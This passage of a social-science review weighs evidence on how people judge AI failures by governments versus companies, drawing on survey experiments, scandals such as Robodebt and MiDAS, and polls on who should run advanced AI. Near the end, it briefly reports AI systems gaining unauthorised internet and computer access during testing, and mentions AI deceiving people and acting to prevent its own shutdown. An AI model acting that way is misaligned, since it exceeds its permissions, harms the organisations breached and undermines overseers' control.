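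Pearce and colleagues also divided participants into three groups with different patterns of choices. The same division for each group gives very different results:

| Group | Share of sample | Australian company | International company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy matters most | 40% | 0.6 points | 6 points |
| Averse to AI | 42% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Concerned about AI | 18% | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure |

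The first group hardly cared whether the Department or an Australian company owned the algorithm, and the difference was not statistically significant. The third group's coefficient for accuracy was negative, probably because these people paid so much attention to ownership and the AI's role that their choices contain little information about accuracy, rather than because they preferred a worse AI. The average of 13 points describes people in the first group poorly and is meaningless for the third.

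After each choice, participants said whether they would attend screening if the programme introduced the option they had picked. This comes closer to measuring acceptance than a forced choice does. Some 57% always said yes. Another 12% always said no, so an estimate of how much extra accuracy would make up for private ownership does not describe what they would accept. The remaining 31% changed their answer from one option to another, so only they revealed a limit within the range that the researchers tested.

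### When people make little use of accuracy

People may pay much less attention to accuracy when they aren't comparing systems in a table. For *Algorithms in the public sector*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,661 Germans about either an algorithm that predicts burglaries for the police or one that predicts skin cancer. Half the respondents saw examples of algorithms that correctly identified 5% to 15% of burglaries or cancers, and the other half saw examples of algorithms that identified 85% to 95%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the better performance raised support for using such algorithms by only 0.02 to 0.03.

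Trust in the responsible institutions, such as the police and courts or hospitals and the health ministry, seemed to matter much more. Support was 0.11 to 0.17 higher at the highest possible level of trust than at the lowest, after adjusting for attitudes to technology and other differences between people. Wenzelburger and colleagues concluded that an algorithm's performance affects acceptance much less than its social context does.

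That comparison overstates how much trust matters, because few people are at either extreme. Support was about 0.03 higher among people with one standard deviation more trust, roughly the same as the difference in support between the good and the bad algorithm. It is still surprising that a difference of about 80 percentage points in detection had so small an effect. If we applied the conversion here, one standard deviation of trust would be worth about 75 percentage points of detection.

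The study's design explains at least part of this. Respondents saw several examples with different features, then answered questions about such algorithms in general rather than those examples. Many spent too little time on the introduction to have taken it in. They may not have known what a good detection rate was, and a low rate is not obviously worse than having no algorithm. Someone could reasonably support a tool that predicts 10% of burglaries if it raises few false alarms, but the treatment varied only the share of true cases the algorithm found.

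The survey does not show that people would tolerate more errors from a trusted operator, because the researchers assigned performance at random but only measured trust. People who like the police may differ from others in ways the adjustments miss. All the questions were about public-sector algorithms, so the survey provides no comparison with companies.

How much weight people give to performance also depends on the range they are offered. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), Toh, Chan and colleagues asked 596 people in Singapore to choose between medical AI systems. Who was responsible for the system's suggestions, the doctor or the AI itself, accounted for 31.5% of the total importance of all the features, and the quality of the suggestions for about 9%. But even the worst system was as good as a doctor, so quality had little chance to affect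 people's choices. Nobody had to accept advice worse than a doctor's to get the arrangement they preferred.

Horvath and colleagues' participants put more weight on accuracy than on most institutional features, perhaps because they saw the accuracy figures side by side and the worst was one error in five decisions. The study's conversion between accuracy and institutional features is probably a better guide to a public debate in which people know the error rates of both systems. The German survey may better reflect ordinary life, where most people never see an error rate and may go by what they think of the institution.

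### Reacting differently to the same rise in errors

The conversion works only if an extra error reduces support for a government's system and a company's system by the same amount. But people may react more strongly to errors from one of them. The invented figures below show the share of people who accept a government's system, with two possible versions for a company's.

| Failure rate | Government | Company that people dislike from the start | Company that people punish more for errors |
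|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 4% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 6% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 8% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Half of the people still accept the government's system at a failure rate of 8%. For the company they dislike from the start, half still accept the system at 6%, and for the company they punish more for errors, half still accept it at 4%. D is positive for both companies, but people respond to their errors differently. Each 2-point rise in the failure rate lowers acceptance by 10 points for the company they dislike from the start, the same as for the government, and by 20 points for the company they punish more for errors.

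An average difference between operators cannot distinguish these patterns. Across all five rows, acceptance averages 70% for the government, 60% for the company that people dislike from the start and 50% for the company that they punish more. A researcher who saw only the averages would know that people preferred the government but not whether errors had anything to do with it. To find out, the analysis needs an interaction term, which lets the effect of errors differ between operators:

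support = α + τ × private − β × failure rate + κ × private × failure rate

Here α is support for a government system that makes no errors, and "private" is 1 for a company and 0 for a government. If κ is zero, the lines for the two operators are parallel, and the conversion, −τ/β, is the same at every error rate. If κ is negative, people punish the company more for each additional error, and no single conversion exists. In the invented example, the failure rates that 70% of people accept from the government and from the company that people punish more differ by 2 points, while the rates that half accept differ by 4 points.

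Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure acceptance. A preference that raises acceptance from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.5, but multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises 90% acceptance only to about 93%. The operator effect would then seem to shrink in percentage points when acceptance is high, even though the change in odds is the same. Reading each operator's limit from its own curve avoids this problem, because the limit is just the failure rate at which a given share of people accept the system.

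Neither Horvath and colleagues nor Pearce and colleagues report whether private involvement changed the effect of accuracy. Their results are averages over all the accuracy levels tested. It is hard to guess whether private involvement would make accuracy matter more or less. In the Dutch survey, a poor ranking seemed to hurt public providers more than private ones. If people judge AI systems the same way, they could prefer the government on average but react more strongly to each of its errors, so its advantage would shrink as the failure rate rose.

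Horvath and colleagues' data could provide a first test of whether people's reactions to errors depend on who developed the system, because the study assigned developer and accuracy independently. In the visa analysis, 1,958 people each compared five pairs of systems, which gives nearly 20,000 descriptions covering every combination of developer and accuracy. The researchers did estimate how the effect of private development varied with the amount of human involvement, and those estimates had standard errors of about 0.02. With similar precision, a difference in reactions to errors would have to reach about 0.04 to be detectable, which is almost as large as the penalty for private development. Detecting a smaller difference would take a larger experiment, preferably one that varies who runs the system as well as who built it.

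## Blame after AI failures by governments and companies

Experiments and real scandals both provide evidence about whom people blame after an AI system harms someone. People may blame a government or company heavily for a failure without insisting on a low failure rate. Failures also change how risky people think the next system is, which can affect whether they accept it.

### Whether an algorithm shields the agency that uses it

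Walker and colleagues found that politicians can escape some blame for bad roads by paying a company to repair them. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) tested whether using an algorithm protects public organisations in a similar way. In their experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, reported in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, participants held the public organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans.

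People assigned more responsibility for the discrimination when the algorithm had been developed in-house than when an outside developer had supplied it. This fits a theory, described in the mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), that blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. An agency that writes its own software has more chances to find a bias in it.

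Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. This would be less serious if people held the contractor responsible instead, because somebody would still have to answer for the harm. Earlier research reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggests that people do hold developers responsible for harm caused by a machine. Respondents held its users responsible too, but expected the developers to pay more.

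A study that compared a government agency using bought software with an insurer using its own could mistake the effect of developing software in-house for a difference between governments and companies.

A Chinese experiment produced a different result from the Dutch one. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2024) asked 1,098 people about administrative errors by government authorities. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made the error or assisted with the decision than when human decision-makers had made the error.

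The Dutch study was about discrimination and the Chinese one about administrative errors, but that may not explain why their results differ. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that people see less prejudice behind an algorithm's discrimination than behind a person's. If so, using an algorithm should reduce blame most when the failure is discrimination, yet it did not reduce blame for the Dutch organisations.

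The two studies also measured different things, and a person can hold an agency responsible for correcting a mistake without being angry with it. Dutch respondents had also lived through a national childcare benefits scandal that involved an algorithm, so they may already have rejected the excuse that a computer was to blame. With one study in each country, it is impossible to tell which of these explanations is right.

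### Comparing the discount for companies with the discount for governments

Companies seem to benefit from blaming an algorithm, at least in some cases. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports that people are less likely to find a company legally liable if it discriminated through an algorithm. Research on brand scandals also finds that people think less badly of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did.

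Together with the Dutch result, this might suggest that people blame governments more than companies for AI failures. That does not follow. Let B be the blame an operator receives, and let A be the change in blame when an AI system makes the error instead of a person. Then

B(public, AI) − B(private, AI) = [B(public, human) − B(private, human)] + [A(public) − A(private)]

The Dutch and company studies provide evidence only about whether using an algorithm instead of a person changes blame differently for governments and companies. They don't show which of the two people blame more for an algorithm's error. As an invented example, suppose people give an agency 5 points of blame out of 10 for an error, whether a person or an algorithm made it, and give a company 7 points if a person made it and 6 if an algorithm did. Using an algorithm reduces blame only for the company, but people still blame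 the company more than the agency. The studies also used different countries, cases and measures, so even the comparison of changes in blame is uncertain.

### How one failure affects the next system

Bad news about one AI system can make people expect errors from others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this effect, with 3,724 participants in total. In one, participants read an article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas. The state cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 after a reassessment by either an algorithm or a person, depending on the version of the article. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

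On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the second algorithm 5.32 and the second person 4.84. Similar experiments found a gap of about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology.

The researchers attribute the gap in expected errors to people's belief that algorithms are all much the same. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people doing the same job (5.60 against 4.46). The gap almost disappeared when participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common, and it disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

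Every group in the experiments read about a failure, so some of the gap could reflect participants' existing doubts about algorithms. But a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants learned that states use different ones, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

In several experiments, participants also read that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. They still expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person. A recent scandal may therefore be another reason people doubt a stated failure rate. But the figure described benefit calculations in general, so participants could reasonably have thought algorithms did worse than average.

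The failures also made people less willing to use public services. In one experiment, parents read about mistakes made by either an algorithm or a person, then rated how likely they would be to apply for cash assistance from a state that used the same method for its calculations. Those who read about the algorithm gave ratings about one point lower on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, trust in a police department averaged 2.52 when it planned to use an algorithm and 4.02 when it planned to use a person.

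All these failures happened in government, so the experiments do not show whether a company's failure would spread as far. If people see all algorithms as alike, an agency's scandal should also make an insurer's software seem riskier, and the operator effect might not change. If they see "government AI" as a separate category, the scandal would affect other agencies most. Longoni and colleagues expect the pattern to extend to companies. They cite Best Buy, an American retailer whose contractor's algorithm wrongly banned customers from returning products. The resulting lawsuit also named other companies that had automated their refund policies.

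Another experiment compared algorithms with brands. After a scandal over wrongly calculated unemployment benefits, participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail than another brand (5.14 against 4.21). But they believed that people had made most of the brand's decisions, so the experiment compares software with humans more than governments with companies.

### Bias, opacity and unresponsiveness

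People's reactions also depend on what is wrong with the system. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson surveyed 1,460 Americans in June 2019 about a local government algorithm that predicted either a child's risk of abuse or a defendant's risk of missing trial. Some respondents read only a basic description, while the others also read about one of three faults. The table shows how far each fault lowered ratings on a scale from −10 to 10.

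| Fault | Feelings about the system | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

The effects of bias are about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers conclude that people care most about fairness, then transparency, then human contact. The order is the same in every column, but the differences between bias and lack of transparency are only slightly larger than their standard errors, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. The evidence that bias is worse than a lack of human contact is stronger. Liberals and conservatives reacted similarly, as did people who read about children and people who read about defendants.

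People could therefore blame two operators with the same failure rate to different degrees if one operator's errors mainly affect a minority, or if only one can explain its decisions. The study cannot show whether people would forgive bias more or less easily from a company than from a government, because a government ran the algorithm in every version.

### An employer and a state agency

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, appears to offer the missing comparison. In an experiment, the researchers presented 5,000 people in the United States with two cases. In the first, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant after assessing a CV and a video interview. In the second, a state unemployment agency wrongly flagged an application as possible fraud and refused benefits to someone who was entitled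 to them. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to a version with either an AI algorithm or human decision-makers.

| Case | Called the AI process unfair | Called the human process unfair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 65% | 23% | 42 points |
| State agency | 70% | 42% | 28 points |

These results could support opposite conclusions about how people judge governments and companies that use AI. More people called the AI process unfair when the agency used it, which suggests that people are stricter with the state. But replacing humans with AI led to a smaller rise in the share who saw unfairness in the agency's case, which suggests that people mind AI less when the state uses it.

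Neither conclusion is justified, because the cases differ in more than the operator. The agency's decision was clearly wrong, since the claimant met the requirements, but the employer's may not have been, because employers often reject good applicants for legitimate reasons. Treyger and colleagues point out this difference. It could explain why more people thought the agency's human process was unfair than thought the employer's was, which left less room for AI to increase the agency's share.

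Everyone read about the employer first, and those who had read about its AI were more likely to call the agency's AI unfair than those who had read about its human staff (74% against 65%). The 65% figure, which comes from people without that earlier exposure to AI, is close to the share who called the employer's AI unfair. Even so, people may not treat the two operators equally. If they normally judge a clear error more harshly than a debatable decision, the similar ratings could hide some leniency towards the agency.

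Nor does the text say that the employer was a company. It refers only to "a well-known organization", which could be a public hospital.

The questions about legal action have a similar problem. Among people who thought the AI process unfair, 87% said they would probably complain or appeal against the agency, compared with 49% against the employer. People refused benefits can usually appeal, while rejected job applicants rarely can. The difference may reflect what people think they can achieve rather than how much they blame each operator.

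In each case, people were at least as willing to take most forms of legal action against an AI decision as against a human one. For example, 48% would probably join a class action over the employer's AI, compared with 42% over its human assessors. However, the comparison includes only people who had already called the decision unfair. Many more people did so when AI made the decision, so the two groups may differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

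The experiment is more informative about perceived risk. The agency made the same mistake in both versions, but 72% agreed that the AI process might lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% for the human process. A single publicised error may raise the failure rate people expect from AI, as Longoni and colleagues' experiments also suggest.

### Three failures of government systems

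Real scandals involve much larger harms than these short descriptions do. Michigan's unemployment agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which private contractors had built. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the state seized millions of dollars from them. One family described by Longoni and colleagues was fined $10,000, lost three years of tax refunds and filed for bankruptcy. The state later dropped the charges against the family and paid back $6,000. In 2022, it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

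Michigan reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the accusations, but it doesn't measure the share of all claimants whom the system falsely accused. Someone who heard only the 93% figure could easily overestimate the risk to an ordinary claimant.

Australia's welfare department developed the Robodebt scheme and ran it from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and often assumed that they had earned it evenly through the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. The government could then demand repayment of benefits they had been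 entitled to.

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful method to claim money from more than 400,000 people. The government later repaid over A$700 million and settled a class action, and a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and did not learn from data. The software did what officials intended, so blame for the scheme is mostly blame for a policy.

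In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over more than a decade. From 2013, the authority used its own self-learning risk model to help choose applications for officials to check, and the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials often demanded that parents repay the whole benefit over small mistakes, which left many families deep in debt. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state set up a compensation scheme.

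The algorithm was only part of the cause. The wrongful accusations began before the tax authority introduced it, and strict repayment rules caused much of the harm. A survey question about "the algorithm's failure" would therefore leave out much of what angered people.

### Two failures involving companies

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, built and ran its own driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. Cruise's chief executive resigned the following month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

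Much of the criticism was about what Cruise did after the driving error, because regulators said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report in a federal investigation. The consequences therefore do not measure how strongly people react to a company's driving error alone.

The second case, described in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), is a 2023 lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm supplied by its subsidiary naviHealth. The families of patients who had died allege that the algorithm led UnitedHealth to refuse care the patients' doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made all the decisions. The lawsuit was continuing in April 2026, so it is not yet known how many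 errors there were or how long they lasted.

The plaintiffs allege that the tool had a 90% error rate and that fewer than 1% of patients appealed. The 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. If the insurer refused 1,000 claims, 10 patients appealed and 9 of them won, anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9% of all the refusals could have been wrongful, because nobody would have reviewed the other 990. Patients with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal.

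The patients in this case belonged to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide Medicare coverage, so some people might blame the government, as they might with WISeR.

UnitedHealth's defence could affect blame in another way. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, human oversight removed the extra expectation of failure, so operators have a reason to stress that people make the final decisions. Killoran and Park warn about the opposite tactic, in which institutions say the algorithm decided and draw attention away from the people who designed and used it. They suggest treating public anger at AI as a clue to what went wrong. If people are angry at being overruled by a system, for example, its designers may have taken too much control away from them.

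### Why the scandals do not isolate the operator

If a survey found that people were angrier about Robodebt than about Cruise, they might be holding governments to a stricter standard, or they might think that false debt claims against hundreds of thousands of people are worse than one injury. Others might be angrier about Cruise because the injury was physical and severe. Neither reaction would show how people would judge the same failures if a company had sent the debt letters or a city had run the taxis.

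The amount and type of publicity also varied. Tao and colleagues found that people assigned more blame when they were told how deserving the victims were, and news stories often focus on sympathetic victims, such as a disabled woman or a family expecting a baby. A scandal with such victims in the news may lead to more blame than an equally large failure whose victims were not publicized.

Journalists may also find failures in one sector more easily than in the other. Longoni and colleagues cite a count of more than 370 press-reported incidents involving AI and algorithms over about three years, of which 140 concerned government functions. This count doesn't show that companies' systems fail more often, because companies may use many more AI systems and either sector may be better at hiding its mistakes. To compare failure rates, researchers would need the number of times each sector used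 AI as well as the number of errors.

The victims also differed in how easily they could avoid the systems. Medicare Advantage members could change plans or return to ordinary Medicare, although a patient already in a nursing home might struggle to do so in time. Benefit claimants in Michigan and the pedestrian in San Francisco had no such choice.

The operators also faced different forms of accountability. California could take away Cruise's permits, but no regulator could close the Dutch tax authority. A parliament can bring down a cabinet, and a company's board can replace the chief executive. Claimants can sue both governments and companies, but legal immunity sometimes limits what they can recover from the state. So a resignation or a large settlement depends on the available remedies as well as on public blame.

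A better test would follow one system through a change of operator. If a government transferred its claims software to a company and the same kind of error happened before and after, researchers could survey people about each error and compare their reactions. Even then, people might assign more blame for the second error simply because they would expect someone to have learned from the first.

### When several organisations share the roles

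Blame is even harder to attribute when different organisations build, supply and use a system. A US strike in the 2026 war with Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The US military used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir that reportedly ran Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic.

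AI's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

A person who blames "the AI" for Minab might mean Anthropic's model, Palantir's software or the military's decision to rely on them. Another might blame the military for using old intelligence and think AI had little to do with it. Both could say the government was at fault, but only the first would necessarily be judging AI. Until the facts are clearer, the strike cannot be used as an example of a public or a private AI failure.

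Roles were clearer in a 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov. After reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible for such incidents.

| Most responsible | Share |
|---|---|
| Company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
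| Government or regulatory bodies | 8% |
| Company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

The company both developed and operated the system, while the government at most oversaw it, so the gap between 56% and 8% does not mean that people are seven times as likely to blame a company as a government for the same failure. Many people also saw a role for the state in preventing such incidents, with 61% supporting stricter government regulation of AI testing and only 24% supporting industry self-regulation.

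The wording may have exaggerated the gap, because respondents had to say who was most responsible. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which participants who had to divide the blame gave less of it to the company when the AI seemed to have a more human-like mind. Participants who rated each party separately did not blame the company any less. Some of the 56% who chose the AI company may also think the government deserves a lot of blame. YouGov could test whether people judge companies more harshly than governments by asking half its respondents about a government laboratory that had built and deployed the same system, and letting all respondents rate each party separately.

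## Surveys on who should build and run advanced AI

Most of YouGov's respondents blamed the AI company for the testing incidents, and most wanted stricter government regulation. Neither answer shows whether they would prefer a government laboratory to run the AI. Pollsters have asked many questions about institutions and advanced AI since 2018, mostly about who should regulate it or which institutions people trust in general. A few have asked who should build it, and very few who should operate it.

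### Wanting rules and wanting a state operator

The think tank behind AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked US voters to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and no regulation. Standards won by 78% to 14%. It would be easy to read that margin as enthusiasm for the state, but a company that has to meet mandatory standards still runs its own AI. If anything, people who want strict rules for companies presumably expect companies to go on running the systems. (Polls on whether the public should own AI companies concern a different role again.)

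People who support regulating AI don't necessarily want the government to do it. When Fox News asked voters in 2025 who should regulate AI, they were divided between Congress and the technology industry, and only 11% chose the president. Men and voters over 65 preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred the industry.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a more precise measure from an experiment in December 2025. People in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI.

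Respondents preferred rules written by governments over rules written by technology firms by about 3 percentage points, but they preferred rules meant to protect people's safety over rules meant to promote innovation by 12 points. The two effects can roughly be added together, so people would be expected to choose safety rules written by firms about 9 points more often than innovation rules written by governments. Respondents also gave proposals written by firms an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that most of them would accept rules written by either.

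Even the 3-point preference for government may overstate how much people cared before they had thought about it. The preference was only about 1 point in the first set of proposals people saw. Compared with that first set, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The preference was also about 9 points stronger among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these.

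People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, and this preference was strongest in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

People who trusted their government were no more likely than others to think that AI needs regulating, so it is hard to treat support for regulation as a sign of trust in government.

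### Whom Americans would trust to operate advanced AI

The survey question that comes closest to comparing a government with a company as operator is from RAND. In March and April 2025, for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices, in random order, were the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

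"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the people who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships. Both partnerships came ahead of the US government and private firms, which each had moderate support.

Less than half of the people who expressed a preference therefore chose the US government, private firms, a foreign government or no oversight. A plan for the US government alone to run frontier AI would start as the first choice of a minority, as would a plan to leave it entirely to companies.

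We can learn little from people's first choices about what else they would accept. Some people who chose a public-private partnership may have wanted the government involved and might be content for it to run the AI alone, while others may have chosen it because it keeps companies involved. A question about second choices would have shown whether these people prefer a government or a company when no partnership is available, which is the comparison needed to estimate an operator effect.

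The word "partnership" also doesn't specify who runs the system. Sargent and colleagues describe public-private partnerships as typically combining government licences with day-to-day management by industry, so companies operate the system and the state oversees it. But respondents chose from a list of names, and some may have imagined a government agency running software it had bought from a company. Likewise, a "multinational partnership" could mean several governments working together, as the researchers intended, or a group of multinational companies. These answers show support for hybrid arrangements, but it would be a mistake to add them to the total for either the public or the private sector.

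The phrase "manage and operate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either running AI or overseeing it. The researchers chose it because they thought people would find it easier to answer than an abstract question about governance, but they interpreted the answers as views about who should oversee AI. One of the options, "no oversight necessary", makes sense only as an answer about oversight. A respondent who chose the US government may have wanted civil servants to run the AI, or may only have wanted them to oversee the companies that run it. Asking half the sample who should operate the systems and the other half who should oversee them would have separated the two views.

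### Why "none of the above" came first

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion. This is plausible because, in a 2018 survey cited by Zhang and Dafoe, half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed.

But some people may have meant the answer literally, because they trust neither companies nor governments with very capable AI. That opinion matters a great deal for acceptable risk, since a person who holds it might reject the system at any failure rate.

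Others may not have found their preferred institution on the list. Just before this, the researchers had asked how important it was for a responsible body, such as the US government or a non-profit organisation, to oversee the most capable AI. But the list of possible operators included no non-profit or university. In *AI Governance*, a survey report from the American non-profit Fathom, people trusted independent experts and non-profits to ensure safeguards on AI more than they trusted technology companies, federal agencies or elected officials. If RAND had offered "an independent non-profit", far fewer people might have chosen "none of the above".

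### Who leans towards the government and who towards companies

The RAND data also show which people were more likely to choose the government than private firms. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of giving a particular answer instead of "none of the above". Subtracting one answer's coefficient from another's compares the two answers directly.

People rated the importance of monitoring advanced AI on a scale that went up to 10. Each extra point raised the coefficient for the US government by 0.111 and lowered the one for private firms by 0.097, so the odds of choosing the government rather than firms were multiplied by

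e^(0.111 + 0.097) ≈ 1.23

These odds were about 2.8 times as high for someone who rated monitoring at 10 as for an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5. This could mean that people who worry most about AI distrust the companies building it, or that people who generally like government favour both monitoring and public operation.

Concern about China had almost no effect on whether people chose the government or private firms. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government (0.135 per point), but also more likely to choose private firms (0.108). This worry seems to make people want an American operator of either kind.

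Men's odds of choosing private firms over the government were nearly twice as high as women's. Every older generation was more likely than Generation Z to choose private firms, but none was detectably more likely to choose the government. The researchers did not test any of these direct comparisons for statistical significance, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The popularity of multinational partnerships should be interpreted with some caution. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of people in the same survey rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Fathom found that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence drops sharply when people read that the United States would have to give up some control, and RAND's respondents read nothing about giving up control.

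### Who should decide whether to build it

In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults who should decide whether and how to develop "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The survey was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For both kinds of AI, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

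*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that the national agencies were a very close second, but this is not evidence that people want those agencies to build or run the AI. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Private companies make most medicines and a public agency decides whether they can sell them, so people who like that model want a powerful public overseer and, presumably, a private developer.

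Some of this support may also be shallow, because people rated each approach separately and could agree with conflicting ones. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

Bryson Gillette also grouped people by their scores on a test of what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores ranked technology companies first, while those with the highest scores put scientific organisations in the top two places. Some of the questions asked whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects awareness of AI's dangers. The result therefore does not establish that people turn against companies as they learn more. People who described themselves as experts, or who used AI often, were more open to a role for technology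 companies, much like those with low scores.

### The picture in 2018

In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans separately about building AI and managing it. About 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's best interests, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies.

The 2018 survey also included a question about managing the development and use of AI, which is closer to oversight. On this question, 41% of respondents had confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. Americans therefore trusted companies more than the government even in a role that people now often want the government to fill. Later surveys used different wording, so the difference between the 2018 and 2025 results does not measure a change in opinion.

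The labels "government" and "company" both covered a wide range of institutions. People trusted each of the big technology companies less than they trusted "tech companies" as a group. More than four in ten had no confidence in Facebook, which had recently been at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Among public institutions, people trusted the military about as much as universities, and the federal government much less than either. A proposal for "the government" to build frontier AI might therefore be more popular if people pictured a military laboratory than if they pictured Congress. Similarly, the sheriff's office had an advantage over the FBI among some Americans.

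### Big Tech and big government

The clearest sign of a turn against companies comes from a question about whether big government or big technology companies pose the greater threat to the country's future, which is not specifically about AI. In 2019, 58% of US voters chose big government and 35% chose big technology companies, according to Fox Business' *Voters optimistic about economy, divided on Trump's tariffs*. By June 2026, 47% chose big government and 52% chose big technology companies, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

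The 5-point lead in 2026 could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the gap between two answers in a poll of this size is about 6 points. The 28-point swing since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance. Part of the swing may come from a change in method. In 2019, pollsters interviewed everyone by telephone and 7% of voters chose neither threat, whereas in 2026 about a quarter of voters answered online and only 1% chose neither. But a drop in voters choosing neither cannot explain the 11-point fall in the share naming big government.

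So voters have become more worried about technology companies relative to the government, without becoming confident in the government. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI, a figure that had barely changed since 2023. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that trust in both government and industry to regulate AI had stopped changing.

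In the CBS poll, large majorities also thought that AI companies encourage people to use AI because the companies want to gain power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and make everyday tasks easier. This resembles the familiar stereotype of the two sectors, although people doubted the government's policy rather than its ability to run software.

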